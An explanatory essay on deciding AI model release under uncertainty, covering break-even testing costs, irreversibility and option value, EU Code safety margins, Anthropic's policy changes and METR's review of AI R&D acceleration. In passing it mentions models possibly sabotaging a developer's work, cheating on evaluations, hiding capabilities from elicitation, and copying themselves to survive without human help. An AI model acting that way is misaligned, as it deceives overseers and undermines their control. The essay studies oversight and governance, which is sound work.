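Tox21 records the results of laboratory toxicity tests on chemical compounds. Mansouri and Arai used seven of the tests to predict the result of another, called SR-p53. They grouped compounds with the same seven results and found that in 97.9% of the groups, some compounds were positive on SR-p53 and others were negative. No scoring method can separate compounds whose recorded results are identical, so telling them apart requires a different measurement.

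JARVIS is a materials dataset. The task was to use a material's predicted formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) to decide whether its band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity, is above a set level.

The two-step rule decides a case immediately only if all similar past cases had the same answer. For Tox21, it also requires at least 50 similar cases. All other cases get the missing measurement before a decision.

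| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if every case is decided at once | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions under the two-step rule | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases the two-step rule decides at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Break-even cost of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a wrong decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The break-even cost of a measurement is the cost of a wrong decision times the number of wrong decisions avoided per measurement. If a wrong decision about a material costs $1,000, the two-step rule beats deciding everything at once as long as a measurement costs less than $207.

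The fall in errors is less impressive given that the rule sent more than 97% of cases for measurement in both datasets and the study treats the measured answer as correct. A fairer comparison would include measuring every case. For Tox21, the two-step rule is never the cheapest of the three options, because measuring every case is cheaper when a measurement costs up to about 4% as much as a wrong decision, and deciding every case without measuring is cheaper above that. For JARVIS, the two-step rule is the cheapest when a measurement costs between about 5% and 21% as much as a wrong decision.

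These figures weight both kinds of error equally. Mansouri and Arai also give a formula that weights each avoided error by how bad it is. If every error avoided in Tox21 were a missed toxic compound, and missing one were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even would rise to about 24% of the loss from a false alarm.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the number of cases measured. In a separate trial on 187 materials, Mansouri and Arai compared rules for choosing one extra measurement. When they chose the measurement based on what would settle the decision, they got a second way of calculating the band gap, and could then decide 72% of new cases, with 0.54% wrong. When they chose the measurement most like the benchmark, or the most uncertain one, they could decide only 15.1%, with 3.69% wrong. This was an easy test, because the second band gap calculation had a correlation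 of 0.98 with the answer and the only alternative was a noisy copy of the formation energy. But a developer unsure about elicitation faces a similar choice. Another hundred tasks with the same prompts would resemble the evidence it already has, while one attempt by a better-equipped team could settle the question.

### When release is irreversible

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access later, though it can't undo harm already done. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, so the release can't be reversed. Economists have studied irreversible choices since Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, when a society should develop wild land that it could never restore.

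Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and people learn the true costs and benefits at the start of the second. If they preserve the land now, they can still choose either option later. If they develop it now, they won't be able to use what they learn.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights. Suppose a released model brings a gain of 1 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 10 a year if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. The expected gain from a year of release is then 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

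| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Wait, then decide with no new evidence | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wait, then decide knowing the truth | 0 | 0.95 | **0.95** |
| Offer access now, withdraw it if the model proves dangerous | 0.45 | 0.95 | **1.40** |

If the developer will resolve the uncertainty in a year, waiting is better than publishing now, even when the usual calculation gives publishing now a positive expected gain. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now is better than waiting, because the developer gains a year of use and can still reverse the decision. The OECD says in its guidance on this kind of calculation that the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, all at once.

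Economists use "quasi-option value" to mean the value of what the developer learns by waiting, which here is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. It can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The gain from waiting is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, because waiting also gives up a year of use. Fisher argued that the quasi-option value was equivalent to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for business investments. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that they differ. The quasi-option value is the value of learning if one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is a net value, so confusing them here would overstate the case for waiting tenfold.

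The case for waiting also depends on how likely the developer is to find out within the year whether the model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5%, waiting is better only if the chance of finding out is above 90%. If the chance of danger is 8%, which is close to the level at which release stops being worthwhile, a 15% chance of finding out is enough.

Kaivanto fits this into the expected-cost rule by adding the lost opportunity to L, the cost of a false release. A regulator that expects better tests soon should therefore use a higher L for an irreversible release than for one it could reverse. If nobody expects the tests to improve, nothing is added to L, though it may still be high enough to justify a restriction.

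### Does expected learning always favour caution?

People also argue against restrictions on the grounds that better evidence may later show the precautions to have been unnecessary and wasteful. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines both arguments with a model of a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much people have consumed in total, as with greenhouse gases.

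If scientists will soon know how toxic a product is, people can put off cutting back on it until they know whether they need to. But their future consumption then depends on what the scientists find, and people who dislike that uncertainty may cut back early to prepare for bad news. Gollier and colleagues prove that expecting to learn more justifies more caution now only if prudence, which measures how much people save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences, that means a relative risk aversion below 1. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions restrictive but plausible.

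Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that if a society builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small, it can't immediately get its money back. A developer that shelves a model for a year may lose engineers and customers for good, and the prospect of learning more is then a reason for a lighter restriction. *Option Value and Precaution*, a later survey by Gollier and Treich, concludes that irreversibility supports early precaution but that other effects leave it with "a weak economic basis".

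### The cost of delay

The cost of a delay depends on what the developer would do without more testing. In the clustered version of the running example, the developer would hold the model anyway, so testing loses no sales. A slow test is still worth less than a quick one, because the model may have less useful life left when the result arrives.

With independent tasks, the developer would release the model now, at an expected cost of 0.12. Suppose that the cost of a needless restriction, 1, represents a year of lost use, accruing evenly. Holding the model for a perfect test is then worthwhile only if the test takes less than about six weeks. A year-long study would cost eight times as much in lost use as the expected cost it removed.

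Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything from it, and some facts about a model emerge only when people use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies a company that can deploy AI now, wait, or run a pilot. If the company waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about how the AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs money and may not lead to deployment, but the company learns from it before making the full investment. The hospital that wants a model to flag dangerous drug combinations could run a pilot on one ward, with pharmacists still checking every prescription.

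In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider what a regulator should do when people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. In their model, wider use reveals problems but can't be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns. The regulator caps how widely the company may use the technology at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, but the company may expand more slowly. Roughly speaking, a company that is keener than society to expand will hold back only when it sees a good reason to, and holding back then benefits society too. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit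 is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

To set the speed limit, the regulator has to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. That still requires a probability of danger and a view of the costs, so the limit doesn't settle the earlier disagreements about either.

Gradual release also works poorly for rare harms. Suppose a developer allows 10,000 uses of a model, checks every one, and finds no harm. By the same calculation as for a clean test, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million similar uses after general release would include 30,000 harmful ones. And if a single user could cause a catastrophe, for example by getting help to make a pathogen, even a small pilot may be a false release.

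## How do developers and regulators allow for uncertainty in practice?

Developers and regulators mostly allow for uncertainty by judgement instead of calculating a cut-off. They keep a margin, add safeguards or wait, and explain their reasons in words. Comparing their decisions with the formal rules can still show how much weight they implicitly give each error.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

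Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep a safety margin. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on dangerous capabilities, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it goes far beyond current industry practice.

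Under Measure 4.1, a company defines tiers for each major risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for the safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and assess the risk again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

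The margin has to cover three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. And the safeguards may fail because people get round them or switch them off.

To add the first two kinds to the running example, suppose the developer takes the upper 95% bound on a model's success rate, raises it by the gains the developer allows for, and releases the model only if the result is below 30%.

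| What the margin covers | Highest score that permits release |
|---|---|
| Chance in the choice of tasks | 22 |
| Chance, and better elicitation that raises success by a quarter | 16 |
| Both of these, and a further gain of an eighth after release | 14 |

The model that solved 20 tasks passes only if the developer ignores both gains.

Doubts about safeguards also affect the choice of setting. In the earlier example with a 7.5% chance of danger, offering the model only to vetted security firms was much better than holding it back. If vetting prevented only half of the harm instead of 90%, the two options would be about equally good.

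The Code sets no formula or minimum size for the margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer that stops at 22 tasks and one that stops at 14 could both claim to comply. In measurement and manufacturing terms, this is a guard band whose width the developer chooses. METR's model language to help companies comply is similarly general. One METR document (2025) bases the margins on "uncertainty levels", and a METR template refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty".

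Under the Code, the margin should take into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer could turn this into a number by working out how much each of its earlier evaluations had underestimated the model, then choosing a margin that would have covered nearly all of those errors. To cover the next error with 95% probability, it would need at least 19 comparable assessments, and with 19 the margin would have to be as large as the biggest past error. The method also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when capabilities are changing quickly.

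The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, may learn more about the margins than the public does. Each company must send the office a report detailing its margins and the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The office could therefore compare companies' margins even if none published a figure.

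American states have also begun to require developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see how a developer treats uncertainty, but the requirement to publish does not by itself set how cautious the developer must be.

### Deriving the capability threshold from a level of risk

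A margin protects against errors in measuring a capability, but the threshold itself may be in the wrong place. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance of a costly cyberattack. It is easier to justify than a capability threshold because it refers directly to what people care about, but harder to check because estimates of risk are so unreliable.

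The 30% threshold in the running example could have come from such a calculation. Suppose that 50 criminal groups a year would use the model to attack a hospital, that an attack gets in only if the model completes the hardest step, and that one successful break-in in 50 causes a serious shutdown. A model with a success rate r would then cause

50 × r × 0.02 = r

shutdowns a year. If society tolerates at most 0.3 a year, the capability threshold is 30%.

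However, the number of groups is a guess. If it could be anywhere from 25 to 100, the threshold could range from 60% down to 15%. With 100 groups, a model with a true success rate of 20% is too dangerous, and a safety margin that covers only errors in the test would not account for this. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed most about quantities of this kind, so the threshold may well be less certain than the score.

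The Code divides the work in much the same way, requiring companies to define their tiers in terms of capabilities and allowing them to add estimates of risk. A company that added such estimates would have to allow for uncertainty about attackers in its margin, although the Code does not list that uncertainty separately.

### A numerical margin that Anthropic abandoned

Anthropic once required a sixfold margin, called a "scaling buffer", between current models and a dangerous capability. The requirement appeared in the early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in September 2023 and sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. A model was meant to be far enough below a threshold that one trained with six times the effective compute would still be below it. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training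 methods.

A buffer measured in compute is hard to convert into a test score because the conversion depends on how fast the capability grows with compute. In the running example, suppose the odds of solving a task double each time effective compute triples. A model's true success rate must then be below about 12% for a model with six times the compute to stay below 30%, a margin of about 18 points. If the odds double only when compute rises tenfold, the limit is 20%, a margin of 10 points.

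In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish the buffer. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Both shortcomings would make a model look further from the threshold than it was.

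Anthropic then dropped the numerical buffer because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise one. The 2024 policy instead required informal estimates of how much models would improve and a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold.

Requiring a positive case for safety resembles Neyman and Pearson's approach, but they also fixed the rate of one kind of error, which here would be wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Anthropic did not specify such a rate, so readers could not tell how strong the case had to be.

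### Precaution in the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. These safeguards include filters on dangerous requests and answers and better protection against theft of the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Opus 4 to help plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for such weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

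OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution and added safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic (2026) later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

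The expected-cost rule would often lead to the same choice. Safeguards that leave most users unaffected cost much less than a hold, so they can be worthwhile even when danger is fairly unlikely. In the earlier three-option example, the middle option was best at any probability of danger between 1.1% and 29%. A developer in that range doesn't have to settle whether its model is above the threshold. Anthropic gives no figure, but its report that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost to the company fits this explanation.

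The choice also resembles a decision in Kaivanto's red zone, where a regulator should restrict without waiting for a test result. Anthropic still ran the tests, but it said quick tests could no longer have cleared the model.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. For the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections. For the higher one, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise governments on how to detect them.

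The company's own plans for the two levels overlap so much that mistaking one level for the other may change the deployment setting only a little. The mistake would matter more under the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, under which a developer whose model reaches the higher threshold should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards or steal the model.

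In February 2026, Anthropic took a different kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. Publishing a report is far less burdensome than delaying deployment, so a lower chance of danger is enough to justify it.

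### What changed about pausing

Precaution is harder to sustain when the stricter setting is a pause, but earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required one in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

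Version 3, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also doubted that any single company could meet the strictest security standards.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

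Uncertainty therefore has opposite effects in different parts of the policy. Anthropic adds safeguards when it is unsure what its own model can do, but its two commitments to delay don't apply when it is unsure what its competitors can do, because both require clear or strong evidence about competitors. The company can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

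The earlier policy limited the absolute risk from Anthropic's models, whatever other developers did. Under version 3, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by the marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other companies' models. This change is similar to the move from maximin to minimax regret, which also ignores harm that no available option would prevent.

A weakness of the marginal argument is that every developer can use it. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and the loss is 100 if both release them, 92 if only one does, and zero if neither does. Each can truthfully say that withholding its own model while the other releases would reduce the loss by only 8. If both release for that reason, the loss is 100, though they could have avoided all of it by both withholding. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are meant to address this problem,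 but they work only if other developers or governments adopt them.

The policy does make it harder to use the marginal argument without scrutiny. If the argument is a major factor in a decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The company must also describe how its models compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

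People who valued the old commitment may see the new policy as a retreat. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that accompanied the release, anticipates complaints about the loss of "hard commitments" and replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair account of the old policy, but it also means that the earlier limit was less firm than a reader might have supposed.

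### The threshold for accelerating AI research

The best-documented recent dispute over an uncertain threshold is about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Models that help build better models could bring on all other risks before anyone can prepare for them.

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for capabilities to advance as much in one year as they would have in two. Anthropic compares this pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The other way is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

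The evidence published in 2026 put the acceleration very close to a factor of two.

| When | Evidence or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR's calculation from figures in the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| 5 November | METR's own estimate of progress since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
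| 9 November | Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not considered to meet the threshold, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of these statements. METR's own estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is based on how fast Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores.

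In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. However, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying, based on later evidence, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

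METR's interval lets us estimate how much the choice of cut-off mattered. If, for illustration, we take 1.9 as the median and treat the interval in the same way as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration exceeds 2. Anyone who thinks that missing the threshold is more than 1.5 times as bad as declaring it too early should then act as if Anthropic had crossed it. If missing it were 20 times as bad, the same uncertainty would put the cut-off at an estimate of about 1.4.

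That calculation covers only the size of the acceleration, but the threshold also depends on its cause and on what is likely to happen next. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress. The right cost ratio is uncertain too. Both errors may do fairly little harm if crossing the threshold leads mainly to more reporting and review, but missing it could do great harm if that delays preparations for much faster progress.

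The figure was 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold, so it would have counted as a crossing under even a very small safety margin. Anthropic's policy has no numerical margin, but it lets the company declare the threshold met if it *expects* a doubling. This acts as a margin in time, because benchmark scores measure finished models, and a developer that waits for the scores to show a doubling will always act late. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

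Relying on expectations lets a developer decide earlier but makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

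Later in November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

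A waiting period is useful only if people learn enough during it to change a decision. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. It covered much more than a single model, but its length suggests that two weeks is enough for prepared tests and too short for an outside inquiry of that depth. The longer period would allow such an inquiry but cause more delay.

### Acting before the threshold

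A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can set an earlier warning level that triggers a milder response. Google DeepMind calls these levels "alert thresholds". In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, because a later version might reach the critical level within months.

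A warning level is a second, lower cut-off on the same scale. The developer carries on as usual below the warning level and applies the full restrictions above the higher cut-off. Between the two, it gathers evidence and prepares. This resembles the industrial system that approved some controllers, rejected others and abstained on the rest, except that a model in the middle range often remains in use while the developer investigates.

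Anthropic turned one of its thresholds into a warning level in 2024. Its first policy had required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, so reaching that level would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. The current policy also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding responses.

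The EU Code similarly requires companies to run lighter tests at set points, for instance after a certain amount of training, and to test more thoroughly if the results call for it. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so the AI Office could later compare it with what happened.

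Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2025 that a developer should investigate further whenever the confidence interval around a result includes the threshold. In the running example, the upper bound is 27.7% if the tasks are independent, so the developer could stop testing. If the tasks come in families, the bound is 31.4% and the developer should investigate further. The advice is simple to follow and directs effort to doubtful cases, where more evidence is usually most useful.

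This approach has two limits. First, an interval that leaves out the elicitation gap may lie entirely below the threshold even when the full range of uncertainty reaches it. Second, further investigation may not settle the matter in time, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. A developer therefore also needs to decide which setting applies while it investigates. If the model stays on general release until the study is finished, a slow study keeps the looser setting in place for longer.

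### Judgement or formulas?

Neither the EU Code nor Anthropic's current policy contains a cost ratio, a tolerated rate of false release or a numerical safety margin. Anthropic's policy does require the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This is the same comparison as in the expected-cost rule, but Anthropic can make it without numbers.

There are good reasons to prefer words to fixed tests and formulas. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or be much stricter than the threshold required. It also found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Its old requirement to use 1% of a model's compute on elicitation could also become outdated as methods improved. A formula also needs reliable inputs, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Experts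 can set such a measurement aside and use other evidence, as METR did, but a developer that had to follow a formula could not.

The drawback of relying on judgement is that two careful people may disagree and be unable to find out why. Anthropic itself warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. If both people had to state a probability and a cost ratio, the numbers might be as rough as the judgements they replaced, but they would at least show whether the disagreement was about the model or about how bad each error would be.

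Flexible thresholds can also move as models approach them. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. METR judged that the threshold had plausibly been crossed as of a date one week after that revision. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define, and it declared the threshold met four months later. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse, which is another reason to settle a threshold before the results are in, as Gekker and colleagues advise.

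### Who gains from a small margin?

Because a developer bears only part of the loss from a false release, it has an incentive to choose a smaller margin than the public would prefer. In the running example, the developer's preferred cut-off is 2.8 points above the public's when tasks are independent and 4.9 points above it when they are clustered. The developer gains more from choosing the margin itself when the test is poorer.

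Competition makes a wide margin harder to maintain. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and late November. A developer that sees its rivals releasing models this quickly has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour, even if nobody there intends to mislead.

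At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then inform the board and the trust, which have to approve the report only when the marginal argument plays a major role. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full text of each risk report. These measures make it harder to hide a weak assessment, but everyone involved except the trust works for or directs the company that a delay would hurt.

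Outside review is a stronger check, and Anthropic requires it when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model above the threshold for automated research. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and its reviewers must have no close personal ties to the company's staff. The trust must approve the reviewer. Anthropic also avoids reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself.

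One such reviewer, METR, found in November that the public risk report understated the acceleration, which nobody could have discovered from the public version alone. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR still needs the companies' cooperation, so a developer that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back.

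Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but outsiders can't evaluate it without seeing the redacted material, and it coincides with the company's commercial interest.

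A regulator could set the margin instead, but it would have its own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's proposals do nothing to keep the officials in charge honest. He also argues that large developers can afford lawyers to shape such rules, and can then use the rules to shut out competitors. An established company may therefore favour a wide margin if it costs its rivals more.

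Officials may also be too cautious for the public's good, because they get blamed for a disaster but get little credit for allowing a useful model. Or they may be too lenient if their government wants its own companies to win. Under the EU Code, the developer proposes the margin and the AI Office sees the reasons for it, so at least someone who doesn't profit from a small margin sees the proposal. But to challenge a margin, the office would need its own view of how harmful each error is, and the Code doesn't supply one.
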